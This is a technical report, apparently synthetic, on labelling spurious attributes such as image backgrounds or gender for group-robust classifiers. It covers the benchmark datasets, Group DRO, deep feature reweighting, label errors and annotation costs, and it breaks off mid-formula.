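# Labelling spurious attributes in training data: what it costs, when it cannot be done, and how to manage with fewer labels

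## What is a spurious attribute, and why would anyone label it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as pictures or comments, into classes. It learns to do this from training data, a collection of examples already labelled with the right class, and it picks up whatever patterns predict the class in that collection. Some of those patterns have nothing to do with what the class means. If most training pictures of gulls and ducks have water behind the bird, a classifier may come to rely on water to identify waterbirds and misclassify a duck in a forest. Researchers call the link between water and waterbirds a spurious correlation, and the background a spurious attribute. Many methods for correcting such a classifier require someone to label the background in each example. These attribute labels can be expensive or impossible to get.

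### A failure that the average conceals

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study this case. Its training set has 4,795 pictures. Of the 1,113 waterbirds, 1,057 appear on water and 56 on land; of the 3,682 landbirds, 3,498 appear on land and 184 on water. A rule that classifies each bird by its background alone is right on 4,555 of the training pictures, or 95.0%, but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

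Real networks fail similarly but less completely. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in the ordinary way, and it classified 97.3% of new pictures correctly on average. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, its accuracy was 60.0%, where random guessing would give 50%. The average stays high because the researchers weighted it by the training proportions, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training data, so getting every one of them wrong would lower the average by 1.2 points.

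The problem wasn't visible in the training accuracy either. The network classified all the training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but hadn't learned enough from those 56 to classify new ones reliably. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and accuracy on the worst combination was 6.7%, which is close to what the background rule would achieve.

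These figures are from 2019, and simple changes to training have since improved on them. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) drew the two classes equally often during training, added some held-out pictures, and got 81.9% on the worst combination. Part of that gain may come from the held-out pictures, which show the rare combinations far more often than the training set does.

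### Definitions

In this report, *x* is an input, *y* is its class and *a* is the value of its spurious attribute. For an image of a gull in front of a forest, *y* is "waterbird" and *a* is "land".

A spurious attribute is a property of the input that is correlated with the class in the training data but does not determine it. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call the attribute "non-predictive" of the class, which is hard to reconcile with a background that gives the right answer 95% of the time. LaBonte and colleagues say more clearly that the pattern predicts the class in the training set but is irrelevant to the true classification. Whether a property is spurious therefore depends on the task. For someone sorting the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the class and the bird would be the spurious attribute.

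A group consists of all examples that share one class and one attribute value, so *g* = (*y*, *a*). Two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. Once the class is known, the attribute determines the group, which is why many papers call attribute labels "group labels" or "group annotations"; they are also called "bias labels". A minority group is one that is rare in the training data, usually because its members break the spurious correlation, as waterbirds on land do. Some papers call such examples "bias-conflicting".

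Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the network parameters θ with the lowest average loss over all *n* training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attribute *a* does not appear in the formula. Every example counts equally, so a group with 1.2% of the examples contributes 1.2% of the terms.

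Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. If group *g* has *n*<sub>g</sub> test examples and ŷ is the model's prediction, then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i = g} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Ordinary average accuracy needs only the classes of the test examples. Worst-group accuracy also needs the attribute of each one, because without it nobody can say which examples belong in which sum.

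Worst-group accuracy can be noisy because it may be measured on very few examples. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the test set contains 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 3.7 points for one of their worst-group accuracies on CelebA. A difference of a point or two between methods on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

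### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on attribute labels comes from four datasets. The group sizes below are LaBonte and colleagues' counts. The accuracies for standard training come from Sagawa and colleagues, except those for CivilComments, which *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) quotes for DistilBERT, a small language model.

| Dataset | Classes | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group | Average / worst-group accuracy |
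|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird, landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% / 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond, not blond | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% / 41.1% |
| CivilComments | toxic, not toxic | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without an identity (four-group version) | 92.2% / 56.0% (sixteen-group version) |
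| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral, contradiction | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation | 82.5% / 65.7% |

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset. Sagawa and colleagues started from an existing collection of bird photographs that included species names and an exact outline of each bird. They cut the birds out and pasted them onto photographs of oceans and lakes, or of bamboo and broadleaf forests, with 95% of each class on its matching background. They didn't need to label the attribute separately because they had chosen the background for each image.

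Because the researchers composed the pictures, they could also choose how many rare ones to make. They split each class evenly between land and water in the test set and in the validation set, the held-out data for choosing between candidate models. As a result, the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the much larger training set. The researchers warned that validation data in an ordinary application would be as skewed as the training data, which would make choosing a model by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier. A method's good results on Waterbirds may be partly due to the even split, especially if the method also trains on validation pictures.

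For the CelebA dataset, introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), Liu, Luo and colleagues had a professional labelling company mark some 200,000 photographs for forty attributes each, over eight million labels in all. Later researchers used two of those attributes, blond hair as the class and gender as the spurious attribute, without paying for either set of labels. Little is on record about how the company worked. *Fairness GAN* (2018) repeats a description of the labellers as fifty paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China over three months. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports errors in the values.

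In CelebA's training set, 98.0% of the men are not blond, so being a man is strong evidence of not being blond. Being a woman is much weaker evidence about hair colour, since only 24.2% of the women are blond. A network that relies on gender will therefore make most of its mistakes on blond men, and LaBonte and colleagues identify them as the worst group.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of these sentences and evidently tended to use a negation when they needed a contradiction, since 76.1% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. Sagawa and colleagues produced the attribute labels with a word search, marking a pair as having a negation if the second sentence contained "nobody", "no", "never" or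 "nothing". The search takes almost no effort, but it is crude, because a sentence whose only negation is "not" is put in the no-negation group.

CivilComments is the only one of the four for which people read the data to record identities. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released 1.8 million online comments with toxicity ratings in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). For 450,000 of them, crowd raters also picked from a list which identities, such as genders or religions, the comment referred to. Borkan and colleagues wanted human readers because a word search would miss phrases like "same-sex marriage". They also used earlier models to preselect some of the comments, so that raters would see identity content often enough. The score for each identity is the fraction of annotators who marked it, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment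 classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023).

The spurious correlation is weaker in CivilComments than in the other three. In the training set, 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of those that mention none. Toxic comments that mention no identity are the smallest group, but LaBonte and colleagues found that standard training does worst on toxic comments that do mention one.

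Researchers use CivilComments in two versions. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for data that shifts between training and use, has sixteen groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities. These groups overlap, since a comment about Muslim women belongs to more than one, and a comment that mentions none of the identities belongs to no group. The other version groups comments by whether they are toxic and whether they mention any of the eight identities, which gives four groups that do not overlap.

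Worst-group scores from the two versions are not comparable. Suppose a model fails on harmless comments about Muslims but does well on harmless comments about everyone else. Its score drops sharply when "Muslim" is its own group, but much less when those comments are pooled with all the others. LaBonte and colleagues therefore excluded CivilComments scores from methods tested on the sixteen-group version. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) mixes the two versions, training with four groups, defined by toxicity and whether a comment mentions Black people, and testing on all sixteen.

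### Four uses of an attribute label

An attribute label can serve at four points in a model's development, and each point calls for labels on a different set of examples.

- Training on all examples. Some methods change the training objective itself and need the attribute of every training example. Group DRO, with which Sagawa and colleagues minimised the loss of the worst group instead of the average, is the best-known one.
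- Correcting a trained model. Here standard training runs first, without attribute labels, and a smaller labelled set then repairs the result. Deep feature reweighting does this by refitting only the network's final layer on equal numbers from each group.
- Model selection. Developers train many candidates with different settings and stopping points, then keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. That takes attribute labels on the validation set.
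- Final testing. Reporting worst-group accuracy takes attribute labels on the test set, whatever the method used before.

The claim that a method needs no group labels often applies only to the training set. LaBonte and colleagues say so in their abstract, claiming good results with "no group annotations (other than for model selection)". In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at methods that guess which training examples belong to minority groups and give those examples more weight. None of these methods uses attribute labels in training, but all of them use labelled examples to tune their settings, and Nam and colleagues call that tuning critical to their worst-group performance.

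Validation sets can also be large. The one for Waterbirds has 1,199 pictures, a quarter as many as the training set. MultiNLI's has 82,462 sentence pairs, two fifths as many as its training set, and every pair has an attribute label. These labels need no human annotation because they are generated by a word search. If people had to read each pair, a method that used the whole validation set would need more than eighty thousand human judgements and could still be listed in a table as free of group labels.

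Papers can report such results more clearly by stating where the attribute is known. *Change is Hard* (2023) separates three settings: known in both training and validation data, known in validation data only, and known in neither. In the third setting, model selection uses worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, because the classes are the only groups available. A few methods work under that restriction. LaBonte and colleagues, for instance, held out 5% of the training data, refitted the final layer on it with the classes balanced, and tuned nothing. They still needed attribute labels on the test sets to find that this helped on three of the four benchmarks and hurt on MultiNLI.

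## How do debiasing methods use attribute labels, and what happens when labels are missing?

Methods that train with attribute labels use them to change how much each group influences training. Group DRO, group balancing and deep feature reweighting all give a group such as waterbirds on land more influence than it has in standard training, which requires identifying the examples that belong to it.

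### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues designed Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group *g*, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

The worst group can change abruptly during training, which makes this form awkward to optimise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore replaced the choice of one group with a set of weights *q*<sub>g</sub>, which are never negative and add up to 1:

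$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

The two forms are equivalent because a weighted average of the group losses can't exceed the largest loss, and it equals that loss when the worst group has all the weight.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Compute each group's average loss on a batch of training examples.
2. Multiply each weight *q*<sub>g</sub> by exp(η*L*<sub>g</sub>), where η is a small step size, then divide all the weights by their sum.
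3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the weighted loss.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, set η to 0.01 by default. Suppose four groups start with weights of 25% each and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. One update raises the last group's weight only to 25.4%, but 100 updates at the same losses would raise it to 68%. In practice the losses change during training, because the network improves on a group as its weight grows.

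This procedure fails on a network large enough to fit every training example. The average loss over all *n* examples is the sum of (*n*<sub>g</sub>/*n*)*L*<sub>g</sub> over the groups, where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of examples in group *g*. No loss is negative, so *L*<sub>g</sub> is at most *n*/*n*<sub>g</sub> times the average. For waterbirds on land that factor is 86. Once the average training loss falls to 0.0001, the loss on waterbirds on land is below 0.009, so little remains to reduce, whatever weights the groups are given. The network may still misclassify new waterbirds on land despite its low training loss on that group.

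Sagawa and colleagues solved this by stopping the network from fitting the training data so closely. They either stopped training early or used an unusually strong ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points across three tasks. The best penalty strength varies, so researchers have to search for it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tried penalties from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and kept the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Group DRO therefore needs attribute labels on the validation set as well as on the whole training set.

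### Group balancing and deep feature reweighting

Group balancing sets each group's weight before training and keeps it constant. LaBonte and colleagues describe two ways to do it. One is to keep the same number of examples from each group and discard the rest, which on Waterbirds would leave 224 of the 4,795 training pictures. The other is to keep every example but draw from each group equally often, so that each picture of a waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as each picture of a landbird on land.

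Balancing gives the largest boost to the smallest group, whereas Group DRO gives it to the group with the highest loss. On CivilComments, the smallest group is not the one on which standard training does worst, so balancing most boosts a group that needs it less.

Equal shares are not necessarily the best ones either. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, treat balancing as one point on a scale. If a fraction α of a class has a given attribute value, and the attribute has *A* possible values, their method trains as if the fraction were

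$$p = \alpha + k\left(\frac{1}{A} - \alpha\right)$$

Here *k* combines two settings of the method. At *k* = 0 the fraction stays as it is in the data, and at *k* = 1 the groups within the class are balanced. Above 1, the minority becomes the majority. For example, 5.0% of waterbirds in the training set are on land, and *k* = 1.5 would raise that to 72%. Asaad and colleagues argue that this overcorrection can improve results.

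Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, balances the data only for the last stage of training. As LaBonte and colleagues explain it, the method assumes that a network trained in the standard way has learned to recognise the bird as well as the background, but that its last layer gives the background too much weight. This layer predicts the class from the network's features, which are numbers computed from the picture. Refitting this layer may therefore be enough to correct the weighting.

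The original version starts with standard training and then takes half of the validation set. It keeps every example from the smallest group, randomly cuts the other groups to the same size, and fits a new last layer to the features of the remaining examples. It repeats this for ten random cuts and averages the results. It uses the other half to choose the strength of a penalty on the new layer's weights.

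The smallest group therefore limits the size of the balanced set. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 photographs but only 182 blond men. Half of it has about 91, so a balanced set of four groups has about 364 photographs, less than 4% of the labelled ones in that half. Labelling another thousand women would not make the balanced set larger. An annotator who wants more blond men can skip everyone who isn't blond, since the class is already known. At the validation set's rates, this means labelling about 17 photographs for each blond man found, rather than 109.

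Using held-out pictures also seems to matter. LaBonte and colleagues quote a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% on CelebA for the original method, while Jo and colleagues give 80.7% for a version that refits the layer on training pictures. The figures come from different runs, but a drop is plausible because the network has already fitted the training pictures and its features may separate them too easily.

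### How much the labels help

Nam and colleagues (2022) compared standard training with Group DRO, using a full set of attribute labels for the latter. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 89.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 88.5% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 91.8% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 93.1% on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose less on the text datasets, from 67.9% to 76.6% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 69.1% on the sixteen-group version of CivilComments.

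Nam and colleagues took the standard-training figures from another paper, and a better baseline would shrink the gain. LaBonte and colleagues got 81.9% on Waterbirds by balancing the classes and adding held-out pictures. Group DRO's advantage over that result is 7.3 points, compared with 16.6 over the figure Nam and colleagues used.

Later papers by Park and colleagues and by Jo and colleagues compare these methods with newer ones, but they take many of the older methods' scores from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Park and colleagues' method, SCER, adds a penalty to Group DRO. SCER compares the average features of examples that share a class but differ in the attribute, and penalises the last layer for relying on the difference.

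| Method | Comparison | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nam and colleagues | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Group DRO | Nam and colleagues | 89.2% | 88.5% | 76.6% |
| Group DRO | Park and colleagues, main comparison | 78.6% | 89.0% | 76.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Park and colleagues, main comparison | 91.0% | 90.4% | 68.5% |
| SCER | Park and colleagues, main comparison | 91.2% | 91.4% | 76.8% |
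| Group DRO, stopped early | Park and colleagues, second comparison | 90.7% | 90.6% | 73.5% |
| SCER | Park and colleagues, second comparison | 91.7% | 91.9% | 77.9% |
| Group DRO | Jo and colleagues | 90.6% | 89.3% | – |
| Hierarchical Group DRO | Jo and colleagues | 90.8% | 90.4% | – |

*All figures are worst-group accuracies.*

On the two image datasets, the older methods are still close to the best. SCER beats early-stopped Group DRO by 1.0 point on Waterbirds and 1.3 on CelebA, while Group DRO's score on Waterbirds varies by 12 points between set-ups. SCER's lead on MultiNLI is larger, at 4.4 points, and deep feature reweighting does poorly there. The two newest methods in the table extend Group DRO and need an attribute label on every training example, so they improve accuracy but don't reduce the number of labels needed. Both papers used ResNet-50 for the image tasks, as Sagawa and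 colleagues did in 2019, so the ranking might differ on newer networks.

### Unlabelled examples

An example without an attribute label can't be included in any group's average. If labels are missing at random, the averages are still right in expectation but noisier, especially for the smallest group. If only a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set were labelled, that would be about 120 pictures, about 13 of them showing waterbirds on land. Deep feature reweighting would use six or seven of those to refit the last layer, in a balanced set of about 26 pictures. If annotators skip pictures for a reason, perhaps because the background is unclear, the averages describe only the pictures they didn't skip.

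Unlabelled examples are the easiest problem to fix, because a model can predict the missing labels. Nam and colleagues trained a network on 993 CelebA photographs labelled with gender, 5% of the validation set, and then ran Group DRO with the gender labels it predicted. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 88.5% when Group DRO had all the true labels.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label puts an example into another group's average, and even a low error rate can badly distort a small group. Suppose annotators recorded the wrong background for a random 5% of the Waterbirds training set. They would mark about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water as being on land. About 53 of the 56 waterbirds that really are on land would keep the right label, so half of the recorded group would be wrong. If the error rate is ε and the minority makes up a fraction α of its class, the wrong fraction of the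 recorded minority is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon(1-\alpha) + \alpha(1-\varepsilon)}$$

which is one half whenever ε equals α. A classifier that relies on the background gets the misfiled pictures right, so the group's average loss looks lower than it should and Group DRO raises its weight more slowly.

Park and colleagues tested how errors in group labels affect accuracy, using groups inferred by a program instead of true labels. Their dataset was ColorMNIST, which contains handwritten digits coloured red or green. The classes are the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and colour is the spurious attribute. When the inferred groups matched the true ones in over 95% of cases, Group DRO's average accuracy was 68.2%; when about 70% matched, it was 54.6%. SCER's average accuracy fell less, from 72.6% to 65.1%. The size of Group DRO's fall is uncertain because its scores had standard deviations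 of six to seven points. Park and colleagues didn't report worst-group accuracy for this test.

However, Group DRO can tolerate surprisingly bad labels. Nam and colleagues' gender predictor, trained on 5% of the validation labels, recognised 75.7% of blond men and 92.7% of blond women. If those rates hold across CelebA's training set, the group labelled as blond men contains about 1,050 men and 1,670 women. Group DRO still reached 86.7% with these labels.

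One explanation is that men make up 39% of the group recorded as blond men, compared with 5.7% of all blond people in the training set, so giving that group more weight still helps blond men. Labels that were only 70% correct helped less on ColorMNIST, where the minority colour makes up about 15% of each class. If the errors were spread evenly, about 29% of the recorded minority would be genuine, only twice the share in the whole class. On this explanation, the benefit depends on how strongly the labels concentrate the real minority, which the overall error rate doesn't measure.

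Errors in the class labels also put examples in the wrong group. The Waterbirds dataset labels three land species, including the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected these labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. This improvement is larger than SCER or hierarchical Group DRO achieved over a well-tuned Group DRO on the same dataset.

### A group with no labelled members

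If a group has no labelled members, its average loss is undefined. Group DRO then takes the maximum loss over the other groups, so it does nothing to protect the missing one. If developers apply group balancing literally, they cut every group to the size of the smallest, which is zero, and have no data left. Asaad and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every group has at least one member.

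The missing group's examples may still be present in the training set without labels, in which case a model can learn something from them. It is worse if the training set contains none. Park and colleagues worked out what standard training does in an extreme case, which in terms of Waterbirds would be a training set with only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They assumed that the features of each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Let *c* be the difference that the bird makes to the classifier's score and *s* the difference that the background makes, both in standard deviations. Then

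$$\text{error on groups seen in training} = \Phi\left(-\frac{c+s}{2}\right), \qquad \text{error on missing groups} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-c}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. If *c* and *s* are both 2, the classifier is wrong on 2.3% of the groups it has seen and on 50% of the missing ones. If the background counts for more than the bird, it does worse than guessing. Bird and background always change together in this training set, so using both lowers the training error and no example shows that one of them is misleading.

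Park and colleagues also removed one of ColorMNIST's four groups from training and tested on all four. Compared with training in which the smallest group had about 3,000 pictures, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.1% to 44.1% for group DRO and from 72.2% to 16.3% for resampling to correct the imbalance. SCER reached 59.6%, probably because one class still had both colours, so the training data still showed how colour changes the features. This only works if colour affects the features of both classes in roughly the same way.

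### Labels too coarse to show a subgroup

Even complete and correct attribute labels can miss a distinction that matters. A group's average loss weights each subgroup's loss by its size. If 95% of a group has a loss of 0.1 and the remaining 5% has a loss of 2.0, the average is about 0.2. Group DRO uses only this average, which is fairly low despite the small subgroup's high loss.

Jo and colleagues tested what happens when the make-up of the minority group changes between training and testing. In CelebA, they trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in testing. In ColorMNIST, they rotated the minority group's test digits by 90 degrees. The group labels stayed the same, and every method used them. They tested Group DRO and deep feature reweighting,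 as well as LISA, which blends pairs of training examples, and PDE, which starts with a group-balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data.

| Method | ColorMNIST, original → shifted | CelebA, original → shifted | Fall on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% → 65.9% | 89.3% → 59.8% | 29.5 points |
| LISA | 73.3% → 42.9% | 89.3% → 60.6% | 28.7 points |
| Deep feature reweighting (on training data) | 59.8% → 28.0% | 80.7% → 50.3% | 30.4 points |
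| PDE | 72.6% → 65.3% | 91.0% → 56.3% | 34.7 points |
| Hierarchical Group DRO | 73.6% → 71.8% | 90.4% → 72.1% | 18.3 points |

*All accuracies are worst-group accuracies from Jo and colleagues.*

Changing the species in Waterbirds did less harm. With the class labels corrected, Group DRO fell from 94.1% to 91.7% and the hierarchical method from 95.1% to 93.7%.

The hierarchical method in the last row is Jo and colleagues' own. An ambiguity set is the collection of data distributions against which a method tries to protect the model. Group DRO's set contains every mixture of the groups, but assumes that each group will look as it did in training. Jo and colleagues' set also allows the examples within each group to change. Their training objective is

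$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\, \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ \max_{\lVert z'-z_i\rVert \le \epsilon_g} \ell(\theta; (z', y_i)), \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

where *z*<sub>i</sub> stands for the features of example *i* just before the last layer. At each step, the method moves these features a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the group weights and the network as Group DRO does. Small groups get a larger allowance because a few examples are a less reliable guide to what the group looks like. In CelebA, the features of blond men can move 7.2 times as far as those of women who aren't blond. If ε is zero, the method is ordinary Group DRO.

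Jo and colleagues chose ε without seeing the shifted test data. They ordered each group's training examples by similarity, held out the fifth at each end, and kept the value that worked best for the minority group on these unusual examples.

The CelebA test is harsh because, after the change, every man with glasses in the training set has non-blond hair, which makes glasses another misleading cue for hair colour. An extra label for glasses would have revealed the problem but not solved it, since the group of blond men with glasses would have been empty. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the shifted scores are probably also based on few photographs. Even so, the best method's 18-point fall is large, and nobody looking only at the original four groups would have expected it.

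### Several attributes at once

Labelling more attributes makes coarse labels finer, but each added attribute with two values doubles the number of groups. With *K* classes and *m* such attributes, there are *K* × 2<sup>m</sup> groups, so two classes and ten attributes make 2,048. Waterbirds' training set would then have an average of 2.3 pictures per group, and CelebA's would have 79. Labelling all ten attributes in CelebA's training set would take 1.6 million labels.

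Most of the groups would have far fewer examples than the average. Suppose a training set of CelebA's size has two equal classes and ten independent attributes, each with a rare value that occurs in 10% of examples. In each class, the group with no rare values would have about 28,000 examples, a group with three would have about 39, and a group with four would have about 4. Of the 2,048 groups, 1,276 have five or more rare values, and each of those would have less than one example on average. Real attributes are not independent, so some combinations would be more common than this and others rarer.

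Groups this small contain too few examples to balance, and Group DRO may put most of its weight on a group with one unusual photograph in it. Optimisation also becomes harder as the number of groups grows. For a simplified case in which the features stay fixed, Jo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the optimisation error that is proportional to the number of groups divided by the square root of the number of training steps. Going from 4 groups to 2,048 would take at least 262,000 times as many steps to guarantee the same error, although actual training may need far fewer.

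Researchers usually avoid the problem by merging groups. In CivilComments, eight identities that a comment may or may not mention would make 512 groups with the two classes. Nam and colleagues trained on a four-group version and tested on a sixteen-group version in which groups overlap. With overlapping groups, two classes and ten binary attributes need only 40 groups, one for each combination of a class and a single attribute value, instead of 2,048 separate ones. The overlapping groups would be much larger, but a model could do well enough on blond men and on blond people with glasses overall while still failing on blond men with glasses.

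## What does it cost to label a known attribute, and when is it impossible?

The cost of attribute labels depends on more than the number a method needs. A developer also has to decide how many people judge each example, pay for each judgement, write instructions and check the results. A rough formula is

$$C = n \times m \times r \times u + F + V$$

where *n* is the number of examples, *m* the number of attributes, *r* the number of annotators who judge each example and *u* the price of one judgement. *F* is the cost of writing guidelines and training annotators, and *V* is the cost of checking.

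At an assumed price of five cents per judgement, labelling gender in CelebA's training set would cost about $8,100 with one annotator per photograph and $24,400 with three. Labelling ten attributes with three annotators each would cost about $244,000.

The formula overstates the cost when annotators record several attributes at once. Suppose a rater needs 20 seconds to read a comment and one second to decide whether it mentions a given identity. Checking 24 identities in one reading takes 44 seconds, while 24 separate readings would take more than eight minutes.

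Extra annotators help only if they make different mistakes. If three people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If they all mislabel the same blurred photographs, the vote is still right 90% of the time but costs three times as much as one annotator.

### Prices and effort on record

Published prices are hard to find. Nam and colleagues write only that attribute labels are "presumably more expensive to collect", because an annotator has to understand both the class and the attribute. That reasoning is doubtful when the class labels already exist. To label the backgrounds in Waterbirds, an annotator has to tell a lake from a forest, which is easier than telling bird species apart.

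The records for CivilComments give amounts of work instead. Borkan and colleagues collected identity labels for only 450,000 comments, a quarter of the total. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, lists 24 identity attributes, including four for gender, seven for religion and four for disability. The first release by Jigsaw, a Google unit, contained roughly 250,000 comments with identity labels, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, and a later one added individual annotations from almost 9,000 raters.

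The number of raters per comment can be large. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their judgments, collected 382,500 toxicity ratings on 25,500 CivilComments comments, or 15 per comment. People may disagree more about toxicity than about whether a comment mentions a religion. At 15 annotations per comment, identity labels for 450,000 comments would take 6.75 million annotations, and labels for all 1.8 million would take 27 million.

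*Fairness GAN* repeats a description of CelebA's labellers that allows a rough estimate of labelling time. If fifty people produced eight million labels in three months of eight-hour working days, with one person per label, each label took about 12 seconds. At that rate, labelling gender in the training set alone would take about 540 hours. But the three months may refer only to recruitment, and gender is probably quicker to judge than many of the other 39 attributes.

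### Experts and non-experts on chest X-rays

The cost of a label depends heavily on who is qualified to provide it. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people without medical training could label the tubes visible in chest X-rays. One of these is the chest drain, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier can wrongly use it as a sign of the disease.

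Two of the researchers, who had no medical background, studied annotation guidelines and then labelled 3,709 images from a US dataset and 1,011 from a Spanish one, PadChest. Each scored every image from 0 (certain there was no tube) to 1 (certain there was one) in steps of 0.25, or marked it as invalid, for instance because it didn't show the chest from the front. For the US images, they kept only the 3,543 labels about which both were certain. A radiologist had separately labelled drains in 1,592 other images from the US dataset.

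| Labels | Examples | Annotators | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 identities in CivilComments | 450,000 | crowd raters | at least 450,000 readings |
| 40 attributes in CelebA | about 200,000 | a labelling company | over 8 million |
| Drains in the US X-rays, expert | 1,592 | one radiologist | 1,592 |
| Drains in the US X-rays, non-expert | 3,709 | two people | 7,418 |
| Four kinds of tube in PadChest | 1,011 | two people | up to 8,088 |

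Cheplygina and colleagues call expert annotation expensive but don't report prices or hours. If a radiologist's judgement cost twenty times as much as a non-expert's, the 1,592 expert labels would cost about twice as much as all the non-expert judgements combined.

To compare their PadChest labels with the existing ones, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

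Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two sets of labels agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters for rare attributes. If two annotators each mark the attribute in 5% of images and agree on 95% of all images, kappa is only 0.47, because they would agree on 90.5% by chance alone.

Agreement between the non-experts and the PadChest labels, measured by kappa, was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes, which enter the windpipe through the neck, and 0.72 for chest drains. It was only moderate for feeding tubes through the nose and breathing tubes through the mouth. But the PadChest labels are a poor standard for judging the non-experts, because they all came from written reports. Software extracted 90.4% of them and physicians the rest, so a disagreement may mean only that a report didn't mention a tube.

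The comparison with the radiologist is less direct, because the radiologist and the non-experts didn't label the same images. Cheplygina and colleagues trained a drain detector on the non-experts' labels and tested it on images that the radiologist had labelled. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a random image with a drain above a random image without one. It was 92.1% on images with non-expert labels, and 92.6% and 89.6% on two sets with expert labels. The non-experts' labels were evidently good enough to train a detector, but the error rates of both sides remain unknown.

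These two annotators were also unusually diligent. They read medical literature and tutorials first, and Cheplygina and colleagues warn that crowd workers, who are paid by the task, would probably spend less time on each one. The researchers write in one place that the annotators received a fifth of the radiologist's labels for training, but in another that they had no access to those labels. If the annotators did use them, some of the radiologist's time belongs in *F*.

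Cheplygina and colleagues recommend non-expert labels only for training. They insist on expert labels for evaluation, because errors in the test labels could make the worse model look better. A sensible budget would therefore assume a low price per label for a large training set and a high price per label for a smaller test set.

### The cost of finding rare examples

When labels are meant to supply members of a minority group, most of the money goes on examples that turn out to belong to other groups. If the group makes up a fraction π of the pool, finding *k* members takes

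$$\frac{k}{\pi}\ \text{examples on average, with a standard deviation of}\ \frac{\sqrt{k(1-\pi)}}{\pi}$$

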